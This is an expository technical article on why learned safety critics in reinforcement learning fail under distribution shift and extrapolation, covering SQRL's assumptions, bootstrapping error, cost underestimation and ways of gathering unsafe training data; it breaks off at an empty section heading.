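# Failure of learned safety critics under distribution shift and extrapolation

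## What a safety critic is and what its guarantees assume

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation, such as a fall or a collision. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or its control software, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. This process can break a robot or hurt someone nearby. A critic that flags dangerous actions before the agent takes them would remove much of that danger, provided its estimates are right. But a critic learns from limited experience, and outside that experience it can rate a hazard as safe, or rate so many harmless situations as dangerous that the agent can no longer do its job.

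### The decision problem

A robot has to carry parcels across a platform with an open ledge on one side. Its *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, such as its position, speed and tilt. An *action* is a motor command. The *policy* is the rule that picks actions, usually by assigning each one a probability in each state. After every action the robot enters a new state and receives a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

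Safety adds a second signal, the *cost*, which here is 1 if the robot has gone over the ledge and 0 otherwise. The standard way to combine the two signals is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted cost stays under a set limit. A limit on an expected total still permits some violations. Requiring zero violations at every step is stricter and harder to learn, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce it with an external filter on the agent's actions.

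Researchers treated danger as a quantity to learn before deep learning reached robotics. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined a policy's risk as the probability that it enters an "error state", and looked for good policies whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold. A safety critic estimates the same kind of risk for each action.

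### The critic's equation

Write Q(s,a) for the critic's value when the agent takes action a in state s. It stands for the discounted probability of a violation, now or later, if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, compute it with a Bellman equation, a formula that ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

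Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here c is the cost in the current state, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E averages over the possibilities. If the robot has already fallen, c is 1 and the second term is zero because the episode is over, so Q is 1. Otherwise, Q is the average risk at the next step multiplied by γ.

Suppose γ is 0.7 and the robot stands one step from the ledge. Stepping forward means a certain fall, so Q is 0.7. From two steps away, stepping forward has a value of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the policy always walks forward. If the policy instead turns away nine times out of ten when it is one step away, and is safe afterwards, the same step has a value of 0.7 × 0.07, or about 0.05. A critic's value is always specific to a particular policy because it depends on how the agent will behave next.

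The meaning of Q also depends on the discount factor γ. With γ set to 1, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL*, Q is the probability that a violation ever happens. Smaller values of γ give less weight to later violations. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.7 by default, to limit how far back from a failure the signal spreads, and blocked actions rated above 0.1. At those settings, an action that leads to a certain fall seven steps later is rated 0.7 to the seventh power, about 0.08, and is allowed. That does no harm if the robot can still stop six steps before the fall, but a heavy robot at speed may not be able to.

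Nobody can calculate the average in the equation exactly, so the critic, usually a neural network, learns it from stored transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken, the next state and the cost. For each sampled transition, the training program computes a target, the right-hand side of the equation, using the recorded next state, an action the policy proposes in that state and a slowly updated copy of the critic. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the target. Over many updates, the cost of 1 recorded at each fall raises the estimates for the steps that led to it. Most targets are therefore the critic's own estimates rather than observed outcomes, and they can contain extrapolation errors when the policy proposes an action missing from the data.

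Some designs change what the critic predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each recorded state by whether the robot failed within a fixed number of steps, and trains a classifier on those labels. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the worst violation still to come under the best available policy. It calls a state *feasible* if some policy can avoid every violation from there. A robot already sliding over the ledge is in an infeasible state. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) still builds on the original equation, for a robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector.

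### Blocking, penalising and getting it wrong

Engineers use the finished critic mainly to filter out dangerous actions and to steer the search for a policy, the two uses listed in *MESA* (2021). Filtering happens while the agent acts. In SQRL, the 2020 method of Srinivasan and colleagues, the program samples several candidate actions, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, and picks from the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, it takes the least risky one. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead hand control to a recovery policy, a separate fallback behaviour that returns the robot to safer states.

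The second use is during training, when the program subtracts the predicted risk, times a weight, from the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the risk exceeds the limit and falls when the risk is below it. A policy trained this way proposes fewer dangerous actions, and SQRL combines this penalty with the filter.

The threshold sets how much risk the agent will take. Srinivasan and colleagues showed this in a simulated navigation task where a narrow bridge runs between two lava pits and random noise disturbs every move. The agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between the pits when it was 0.2.

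At any threshold, a critic can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a dangerous action that it rates as safe, and a *false alarm* is a safe action that it rates as dangerous. The labels used in the literature can be misleading. Keswani and colleagues count "safe" as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a miss, though anyone who thinks of the critic as an alarm would expect the term to mean a false alarm.

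Keswani and colleagues tested three simulated tasks, with a drone, a car and a four-legged walker, and found that the critic had approved the action at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were later followed by a violation. Across five tasks, it raised false alarms on 9% to 32% of the safe steps. The misses are easy to overlook because most steps are safe. On the drone task, 94% of the critic's "safe" ratings were correct even though it missed a quarter of the unsafe steps. The figures don't completely isolate the critic's mistakes, because each step was labelled by what happened in the rest of the episode. Approving a sound action therefore counts as a miss if a later blunder leads to a violation. The policies still stayed within their cost limits on every task, which is possible because those limits allow some violations.

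False alarms affect safety as well as convenience. A critic is over-cautious when it raises so many that the agent can't do its task, and the robot's operator then has a reason to raise the threshold or switch the filter off.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Both kinds of error become more likely under *distribution shift*, when a safety critic is used on states and actions that differ from those in its training data. The shift can come from new states, a new policy or a changed environment.

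New states are the simplest case. If the parcel robot has only worked in the middle of the platform, the critic has no records from the ledge and must extrapolate. If the policy changes, for example because the robot learns to move faster, the old records are still accurate about what happened after each action. But the correct risk values may have changed even in familiar states, because the robot will act differently afterwards. If rain makes the platform slippery, the records themselves are out of date, because the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else.

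*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses "distribution shift" more narrowly, only for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the experience, such as the starting states, the sensors or the dynamics. If a policy learns its way into unvisited states, the paper classes the problem as a gap in data coverage. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since more data from the old environment can fill a coverage gap but cannot correct for a change in the environment, such as a wet floor. It is less useful to the critic's user at the moment of decision, because the estimate may be wrong in either case.

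Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies that meet safety targets in training still meet them when the environment changes. They trained eight safety-constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients, using one patient from each age group, and then tested the policies on patients whose bodies responded differently. Seven of the eight met the safety targets on the training patients, keeping blood glucose in the healthy range 83–89% of the time. On the new patients that fell to 74–78%, and all seven missed the targets. The eighth did badly on both sets of patients. The test episodes ran for seven days instead of one, so some of the drop may come from the longer run. The experiment also tested whole policies, with no critic filtering their actions. Still, the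 results suggest that meeting a constraint in training is little evidence that a policy will meet it elsewhere.

### Two kinds of not knowing

A critic can output 0.3 for two different reasons. The robot may have tried this step near the ledge a thousand times and slipped in three hundred of them. The uncertainty is then *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcomes and would remain after another thousand tries. Or the robot may never have been near this ledge, and 0.3 is just what the network happens to produce there. In that case the uncertainty is *epistemic*, a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. The output is a reliable risk estimate in the first case and close to meaningless in the second, but the two can't be distinguished from the output alone.

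The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed, because measuring an additional feature can shrink uncertainty that looked irreducible (*JUCAL*, 2026). For example, a robot's slips may seem random but become predictable once it has a moisture sensor. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that these two terms are too few for all the meanings researchers give them. Papers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several different mathematical quantities, some of which are poor estimates of how far more data would reduce uncertainty. The distinction is still useful for safety critics, but readers need to check what a number labelled "epistemic" measures.

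### SQRL and its theorem

SQRL is the founding example of safety critics in deep reinforcement learning, and it assumes that a critic trained on one task will stay reliable on another. Srinivasan and colleagues split learning into two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and learns a policy and a safety critic together. The critic trains mainly on recent behaviour that it has already filtered. In fine-tuning, the agent learns a new, more demanding task, with the critic filtering its actions and penalising risk from the start.

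Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulations. An agent navigated around lava pits, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4, and a robot hand learned quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it further. The navigating agent fell into a pit in only about 1% of cases during fine-tuning. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, and the same learning algorithm without a critic fell roughly three times as often. The hand dropped the cube less often than under any competing method, but it did worse at the task than the agent without a critic, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe its policy as sometimes overly cautious.

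The same paper offers a theorem. If the critic blocks every action whose predicted risk reaches the threshold, then every policy the agent passes through during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability below that threshold. The proof runs by contradiction. For the risk to climb higher, the agent would at some point have to take an action likely enough to cause a failure, but a correct critic would have rated that action above the threshold and the filter would have removed it. The argument needs four assumptions:

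1. After pre-training, the critic gives the true future failure probability for every state-action pair that the agent has experienced.
2. Any action that can lead directly into a failure state does so with a probability above the threshold, which rules out small dangers that would each slip under it.
3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that the agent meets in fine-tuning.
4. Every safe state offers at least one action that can lead to another safe state.

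The second and fourth assumptions are about the world, and an engineer can sometimes make the fourth hold, for instance by keeping the robot slow enough to stop. The first and third are about the critic and its data, and the guarantees depend mostly on them. These two also depend on each other. The first covers accuracy only on experienced pairs, so without the third it implies nothing about the new task.

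SQRL's own experiments probably do not fully meet these assumptions. A robot that practised at 0.3 metres per second has probably seen little of what happens at 0.4. In another variant, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25% for fine-tuning, and report that the method still worked. The theorem cannot explain that success, because the critic's values describe the pre-training environment and can be wrong when the friction changes, even with perfect coverage of states and actions. The paper makes the assumptions only for its analysis, not for the experiments, and leaves "out-of-distribution queries to the safety-critic" to later work.

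Later methods depend on the same condition. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that their recovery mechanism keeps the agent out of danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the predicted risk. Six years after SQRL, Shithil and Liu block actions when either the predicted risk or the critic's epistemic uncertainty is high. They still offer no formal guarantee of zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from finite data. Anyone building or judging a safety critic therefore needs to know what happens when the critic is inaccurate even on state-action pairs it has seen, or when the agent meets pairs that the data never covered.

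## How a critic's errors arise and spread in unvisited states

A neural network critic outputs a value for any state and action, including pairs absent from its training data. No recorded outcome has corrected the values for those pairs, yet training uses them to compute targets for other states, including some that are well represented in the data. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called the resulting error in the value estimate *extrapolation error*. They studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset to maximize reward, but a safety critic learns from the same kind of equation and has the same problem.

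### Three causes

*Absent data* is the most obvious cause. If the data don't include the action the policy would take in the next state, the value used in the target depends on how the network generalises from similar state-action pairs. If there are no similar pairs, that value can be arbitrarily wrong. This can happen even when the state itself is familiar. If the parcel robot has stood beside the ledge a hundred times and always stepped back, the data contain a hundred records of that spot but none of walking along the edge.

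*Model bias* is error in the estimate of what an action leads to. The critic learns from recorded outcomes, whose frequencies may not match the true probabilities. Suppose that stepping onto a worn patch of the platform sends the robot over the ledge 15% of the time, and the data contain ten such steps. About one such data set in five contains no falls (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), so the step looks harmless.

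*Training mismatch* can make the critic's estimate inaccurate even when the data include relevant records. Training usually samples records uniformly, so the network fits the most common ones best. If 99 records in 100 come from the middle of the platform and the new policy works along the ledge, the fit is likely to be worst on the ledge, where it now matters most. An engineer can give the ledge records more weight, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that reweighting doesn't help with state-action pairs that are missing from the data.

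### An equation for the error

For a critic that keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, the error has an exact formula. Write Q for the true value, Q_B for the value that training on the data set B converges to, and ε = Q − Q_B for the difference. A positive ε means that the critic underrates the danger. With costs in place of the rewards that Fujimoto and colleagues used, and for a state in which no violation has happened yet, their equation becomes:

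ε(s,a) = γ × Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] × V_B(s′) + γ × Σ p(s′) × E[ε(s′,a′)]

Both sums run over the possible next states s′. p(s′) is the true probability that action a leads from s to s′, and p_B(s′) is the share of the recorded tries that ended in s′. V_B(s′) is the critic's average rating of the actions the policy would pick in s′, or 1 if s′ is a violation.

The first sum is the new error made at this step. Errors in the estimated probabilities are weighted by how dangerous each outcome is, so confusing two harmless outcomes adds no error. On the worn patch, with γ at 0.95 and no fall among the ten tries, the new error is 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.14. The critic rates the step at 0, so a threshold of 0.1 wrongly allows it.

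The second sum is the inherited error, which is the average error at the next step multiplied by γ. Because ε appears on both sides of the equation, the next step's error includes the error of the step after that, and so on to the end of the episode.

If the data contain no attempt at an action, its table entry keeps its starting value, and a table that starts at zero rates every untried action as perfectly safe. A neural network has no separate entries, so its value for an untried action shifts whenever training adjusts the values of similar actions. Training mismatch, which the table equation does not include, then adds to the error.

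For any given policy, the error disappears when the transition probabilities in the data match the true ones for every state-action pair the policy reaches. If each action has one fixed outcome, a single record of each pair is enough. If outcomes are random, even a very large data set may leave some error. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed restricting the policy to actions that resemble those in the data. This is less useful for a safety filter, which must rate whatever action the policy proposes.

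### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose the recordings stop at the edge of a corner that the robot has never entered. The true risk in the corner is 0.8, but the critic has data only from safe floor nearby and outputs 0.05. The robot is three steps away and its policy leads straight into the corner. The data are correct for every step on the way, so the critic's only error at the robot's current position is the one inherited from the corner. With γ at 0.95, the critic rates the present action at 0.95³ × 0.05, or 0.04, while the true value is 0.95³ × 0.8, or 0.69. The filter's threshold is 0.1, so it allows the action.

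Discounting does little to contain an error like this. On a straight path into the corner, the true value stays above 0.1 as far as 40 steps back, and the critic wrongly approves the action at each of those steps. With SQRL's γ of 0.7, the wrong approvals begin only five steps before the corner, but an accurate critic would not reject actions any earlier than that.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls this *bootstrapping error*, after *bootstrapping*, the practice of training an estimate on other estimates. The paper shows that the total error after a round of updates is at most that round's new error plus γ times the largest expected error at the next step. If every step contributes a new error of 0.01 and γ is 0.95, the total can therefore reach 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2, which is twice the threshold in the example.

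Kumar and colleagues also mapped how errors spread in a small grid world. The task was to get from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the agent that supplied the data usually walked to the bottom right. With ordinary updates, large errors spread from squares and actions that rarely appeared in the data to those that appeared often. When the updates used only actions with enough support in the data, the errors mostly stayed in the rare squares and actions.

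### From Hopper to Atari

The first experiments on extrapolation error date from 2018. Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. One agent acted and collected data, while a second learned only from the recordings, using DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time. There were three data sets:

- **Final buffer:** everything an agent did in a million steps of training, with strong random noise in its actions to widen the coverage.
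- **Concurrent:** the experience of a learning agent, on which both agents trained at the same time.
- **Imitation:** a million steps by an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three settings, the second agent did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent result is the most surprising because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. In the imitation setting, the data contained almost only good actions. The network extrapolated high values to untried actions, so the agent switched to them and failed to learn. An agent that kept to actions like those in the data had stable value estimates and matched or beat the data-collecting agent in every setting.

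Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a newer algorithm and expert data. The agent's total reward was negative, while its value estimates were large and positive. More expert data did not close the gap.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari video games and found the same gap, but revised the explanation. To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, they trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active one. The passive agent's values were then no higher than the active agent's, yet it still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that its main source is a flexible network extrapolating from a fixed and inadequate dataset.

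Including more random actions in the data narrowed the gap considerably. Storing more past experience mostly delayed the decline, though Ostrovski and colleagues note that other researchers got strong results from full training histories of 200 million steps, compared with the one million in Ostrovski's standard set-up.

Critics that avoid bootstrapping still extrapolate when they rate states missing from their data. The classifier of Ju and colleagues, for example, learns from recorded outcomes within a fixed number of steps. Because it doesn't learn from its own estimates, an error in one estimate can't spread to others that way, but its ratings of unrecorded states are still extrapolations.

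Two other findings from the Atari games suggest that a critic that is accurate on normal behaviour may still be unreliable. The active and passive networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but agreed less about the rest. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than three quarters of the states. A safety filter is needed for unusual actions, where such networks are least reliable. Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's behaviour. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse. An accurate critic could likewise lose its accuracy through more training on narrow data.

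### Why minimising cost favours underestimates

These experiments were about reward, where overestimates cause the damage. Extrapolation error can go in either direction, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. If the agent instead picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated, so it ends up with actions that look safer than they are.

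A short derivation shows that this happens even when every single rating is right on average. Let the critic's rating of each action a be its true value Q(a) plus noise n(a) with an average of zero, and let a* be the action that is truly the safest. However the noise falls, the lowest rating can't be higher than the rating of a*:

min [Q(a) + n(a)] ≤ Q(a*) + n(a*)

Now average both sides over the noise. On the right n(a*) averages out to zero, which leaves Q(a*), the true minimum:

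E[min (Q + noise)] ≤ min Q

If ten actions each have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's ratings have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected lowest rating is about 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 should block all ten actions, but there is an 82% chance that at least one is rated below it, compared with 16% for a single action. In practice, the bias from choosing the lowest-rated action is probably smaller, because a network's errors on similar actions tend to be correlated, and choosing between actions that share the same error adds no bias.

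Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how underestimates of cost build up during training. Whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, each update pushes the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost. Those low estimates then become targets for earlier states, so the bias accumulates. A safety filter selects actions in the same way while the agent acts, because it allows only those with a low estimated cost.

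Wu and colleagues measured the critic's bias in a common algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier. At points during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did poorly at staying within its limit.

A critic's errors do more harm when it estimates cost than when it estimates reward. To choose the most rewarding action, an agent only has to rank the actions correctly, which it can still do if every estimate is off by the same amount. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the true cost is slightly above the limit and the estimate is slightly below, the multiplier that penalizes cost falls when it should rise, and the next updates make the policy less safe.

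An agent that is still collecting data can correct its mistakes, but correcting an underestimated cost can be dangerous. If the agent overestimates an action's reward, it tries the action, earns less than predicted and lowers the estimate. If it underestimates an action's cost, it also tries the action, but it may discover the error by falling.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested a new way of exploring on five simulated navigation tasks where costs are rare. The critics still underestimated the cost early in training, and the agents broke their cost limits in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that, for tasks like these, the underestimation is the main bottleneck and the exploration method matters less.

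### A memory of unsafe states

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the critic consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO keeps each policy update small and within an estimated cost limit, while PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty on cost with a feedback controller. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, which they used as the true value.

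Both methods learn from data that the current policy has just produced, so old data can't explain the result. Gao and colleagues attribute it to minimisation. Their comparison is stronger evidence for the bias than for its cause, because a critic whose outputs start near zero would also underestimate costs until those costs had propagated back through its estimates.

Their remedy, called MICE, adds an artificial cost near places where something has already gone wrong. The program stores the states in which the latest version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored ones and computes:

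extra cost = √( Σ ξ / (d² + ξ) )

The sum runs over the ten neighbours, d is the distance to each, and ξ is a constant equal to 0.001. The extra cost is about 3.2 if all ten neighbours coincide with the new state, about 0.95 if they are all 0.1 away, and 0.1 if they are all 1 away. The program then rescales the extra cost, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the real cost in the critic's target. This raises the estimates for that state and for the states leading to it.

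The weight prevents overcorrection. It rises when the critic's estimate is below the discounted cost of recent episodes and falls when the estimate is above it. It also shrinks during training, so the extra cost fades and the critic can converge to the true value.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The critic's bias came close to zero. Costs were lower than with the methods MICE builds on, and rewards were similar or better. The paper presents these results as learning curves and gives no percentage for the reduction in violations. Its most definite claim is that MICE never violated the constraint during training on the running tasks. Since the constraint is the cost limit of 25, the robots may still have occasionally broken the speed limit.

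Two comparisons suggest that the location of the extra cost matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant, the policies did worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. On two navigation tasks, they also tried the simpler correction of training two critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they suggest was because the two networks' errors were too similar.

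The memory contains only states where a cost has already occurred, so it can't help the agent avoid its first fall at each new kind of hazard. Whether it helps at a second hazard after a fall at the first depends on how the engineer describes the state. If the description consists of the robot's coordinates, a ledge at the far end of the platform is far from every stored fall, and the extra cost there is close to zero. If it includes the distance to the nearest edge, the two ledges have similar descriptions, and the memory of a fall at one can help at the other.

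The theory does not cover unvisited states either. Gao and colleagues' proof that the critic converges to the true value assumes a lookup table and unlimited visits to every state and action. For applications such as driving, where unsafe experience is very expensive, they suggest filling the memory from existing recordings, which would cover only hazards that someone else has already met.

### When the estimate comes out too high

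Extrapolation can also produce false alarms. If the robot has fallen all along an open ledge, the network may also give high risk ratings to a stretch with a railing, where it has no data. The effect of such an error depends on whether the policy seeks or avoids low ratings.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this directly in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*. They trained agents on Hopper with a speed limit, fixing the weight on cost at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 instead of adjusting it during training as usual. With a weight of 0, the policy ignored cost and the critic's estimates were too high. With the larger weights, the estimates were mostly too low. This fits the minimisation argument, because the downward bias appeared once the policy was trained to reduce estimated cost. However, they tested only one task, and the argument does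 not explain the overestimates at a weight of 0, where it predicts no bias from minimisation.

The weight on cost changes throughout ordinary training, so the sign of the bias can change too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction suits a whole run. They train several critics and drop either the highest or the lowest estimates, depending on whether the average is currently above or below the costs measured in test episodes. In Li and colleagues' navigation experiments, every method began with underestimates, but the bias of their own critic later settled near zero while the competing critics became over-cautious or unstable.

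The direction of the error therefore depends on what the network extrapolates from, how strongly the policy favours low cost estimates, and any correction built into training. An engineer can measure the net effect by running the policy and comparing predicted with actual costs, as the studies of cost bias did, but this comparison covers only the states the policy visits. In the robot's unexplored corner, the critic could be wrong in either direction and the measured bias would still be zero.

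## Gathering enough unsafe experience to train on

More data from the unexplored corner would correct the critic's estimates there, but the robot has to enter the corner to collect it. A safety critic learns what is dangerous from violations, so the better it prevents them, the fewer new examples it gets.

### Two shortages

Violations are usually rare. Suppose the parcel robot records 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, falls once per 1,000 episodes, and only the last 20 steps before each fall contain information about the danger. The data then includes 10 falls and 200 useful transitions out of 5 million, or one in 25,000. If training draws random batches of 256 transitions, a useful one appears about once every 98 batches.

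Examples can also be scarce in the *boundary region*, the states from which some actions lead to a violation and others avoid it. If the robot drives off the ledge at full speed a thousand times, the data contains many violations, but most of the recorded states are either on open floor or in a fall that no action could have stopped. To learn when the robot must brake, the critic needs similar situations that ended differently, such as two approaches at the same speed where the robot braked hard in one and gently in the other.

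In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), one policy trained with three agents and four obstacles collided in 8% of episodes once its safety filter was removed. With 16 agents, it collided in every episode, which the paper attributes to a lack of near-collisions in crowded conditions in the training data. Adding a training term that imitates a filtered controller reduced the collision rate with 16 agents to between 2% and 13%, depending on the variant.

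### How a good average hides the misses

We can return to the robot's 5 million transitions, with γ at 0.95, and assume that each fall was certain during the 20 steps before it and that the risk everywhere else was zero. The true values on the dangerous steps then run from 0.95 down to 0.36. A critic that outputs 0 for everything misses all ten falls, yet its average squared error is only about 0.000016. A critic that rates all 200 dangerous steps perfectly but overrates the others by 0.01 has an average squared error of about 0.0001, roughly six times as large.

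Accuracy is no better a guide, since the critic that misses every fall is right on 99.996% of the steps. To see the problem, an engineer has to compute the error separately for the steps before failures.

### Causing violations on purpose

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples of violations before the agent began learning its task. In the navigation tasks, they started the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In other tasks, a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, so they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise to its movements near the block. They first trained the critic and the recovery policy on this data, then kept updating both while the agent learned.

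In simulation, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than with the next best method, and on a surgical robot 3 times better. These figures are weak evidence of the data's value, because every competing method that had a critic was also trained on the same records. A separate test on the block task is more informative. The method did much worse without the early training, while leaving out the later updates did much less harm. It still did well with 1,000 of the original 20,000 transitions, but not with fewer. If the smaller set had the same share of violations, it contained only about 18 of them.

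The paper also reports how often the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, meaning the critic had flagged the danger. The critic missed the other violations. The ranges below cover two versions of the recovery policy.

| Task | Transitions gathered beforehand | Violations among them | Later violations that the critic had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
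| Maze, seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, seen through a camera | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The block task had the smallest share of violations in its data and the fewest misses. On the surgical robot, more than a tenth of the records were violations, and the critic still missed every later violation. The tasks differ in other ways and the robot results come from three runs, so this is not a controlled comparison. A violation also counts as flagged even if the alarm came too late to help. Still, recording many violations doesn't guarantee a good critic.

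Deliberate violations cause real collisions unless they happen in a simulator. They also cover only the hazards the designer thought of, approached in the way the designer chose. A robot that always drives straight at the nearest wall learns little about clipping a corner while turning.

### Keeping the steps before a failure

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, assembled 2 million transitions for five simulated navigation tasks. Half came from the training history of an agent that ignored safety. Its failures were too similar to each other, so they collected the other million by taking random actions. They then kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. For the parcel robot, this would reduce 5 million transitions to 1,000, of which 200 are useful.

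Agents with a critic and a recovery policy trained on this data committed 86 to 786 violations while learning their tasks, compared with 1,642 to 31,450 for agents without safety measures. These counts exclude the violations in the pretraining data. If the 2 million transitions were counted after trimming, they contain at least 20,000 violations, because each violation contributes at most 100 transitions.

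The method therefore makes most sense when failures do little harm, as in a simulator, or when the resulting critic can be used many times. Some evidence suggests that the critic can be reused. On one task, Zhang and colleagues attached the finished critic and recovery policy to a separately trained policy, and that policy's violations fell from 75% of test episodes to none in 500.

Trimming discards the episodes in which the robot passed close to a hazard but stayed safe. The critic needs these as well as the unsafe episodes to learn where the boundary lies, and without them it may raise false alarms at every close pass. The paper doesn't compare its data mixture with others, so the contribution of the random actions and of the 100-step limit is unknown.

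Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a recovery policy on close calls in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*. Their simulated robot arm moves objects around an obstacle, and entering the zone around the obstacle incurs a cost but doesn't end the episode. They used only runs that incurred a cost and still reached the goal, because the recovery policy couldn't learn safe actions effectively from random data. Random actions can add variety to the failures, but they rarely include a skilful recovery. In a pick-and-place task, the average cost rose from 0.87 to 2.52, above the limit of 1.5, when the data changed from all expert to 10% expert and 90% random actions.

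A backup policy can supply such escapes. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains safety filters for robots with many joints, adding data from the backup policy improved safety. In another variant, where the task policy did not learn to adapt to the filter, safety fell slightly. The paper suggests that the task policy filled the data with unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn.

### Sampling near the boundary

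If engineers know the equations of motion, they can compute the boundary between states from which a system can stay safe and states from which it can't, and place training samples there. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car racing on an oval track. The method looks for trajectories that only just stay on the track. Such a trajectory touches the track edge while moving parallel to it, since a car heading outwards at that moment would leave the track. The method finds these points of contact and runs the equations backwards from them, using the control inputs that the maximum principle selects. The states along the resulting trajectories lie on the boundary.

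The networks were trained with equal budgets and differed only in where their samples were placed. Each network took 40% of its samples from the interior of the safe region and the other 60% either from the computed trajectories or from uniform sampling around the boundary. After 30,000 rounds of training, a two-layer network had a failure rate of 0.66 with uniform samples and 0.30 with computed ones. For a three-layer network, the rates were 0.50 and 0.45, and the gap narrowed with longer training. With uniform samples, the two-layer network overestimated the size of the safe region, so it missed hazards.

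This is direct evidence that where the data is placed matters when the amount is fixed, although the benefit was largest when training was short or the network was small. Calculating the true safe region exactly was not feasible, so the reference for it was a larger network trained for longer. The method also depends on an accurate model of the car.

Without such a model, a training program can collect more data in states that the critic rates close to the threshold, where a small correction changes the decision. But the choice of states then depends on the same ratings that may be wrong. If the critic rates a hazard at 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1, the program never collects data there. Some of the data therefore has to come from states chosen by other means, such as random starting positions.

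### Drawing rare failures more often

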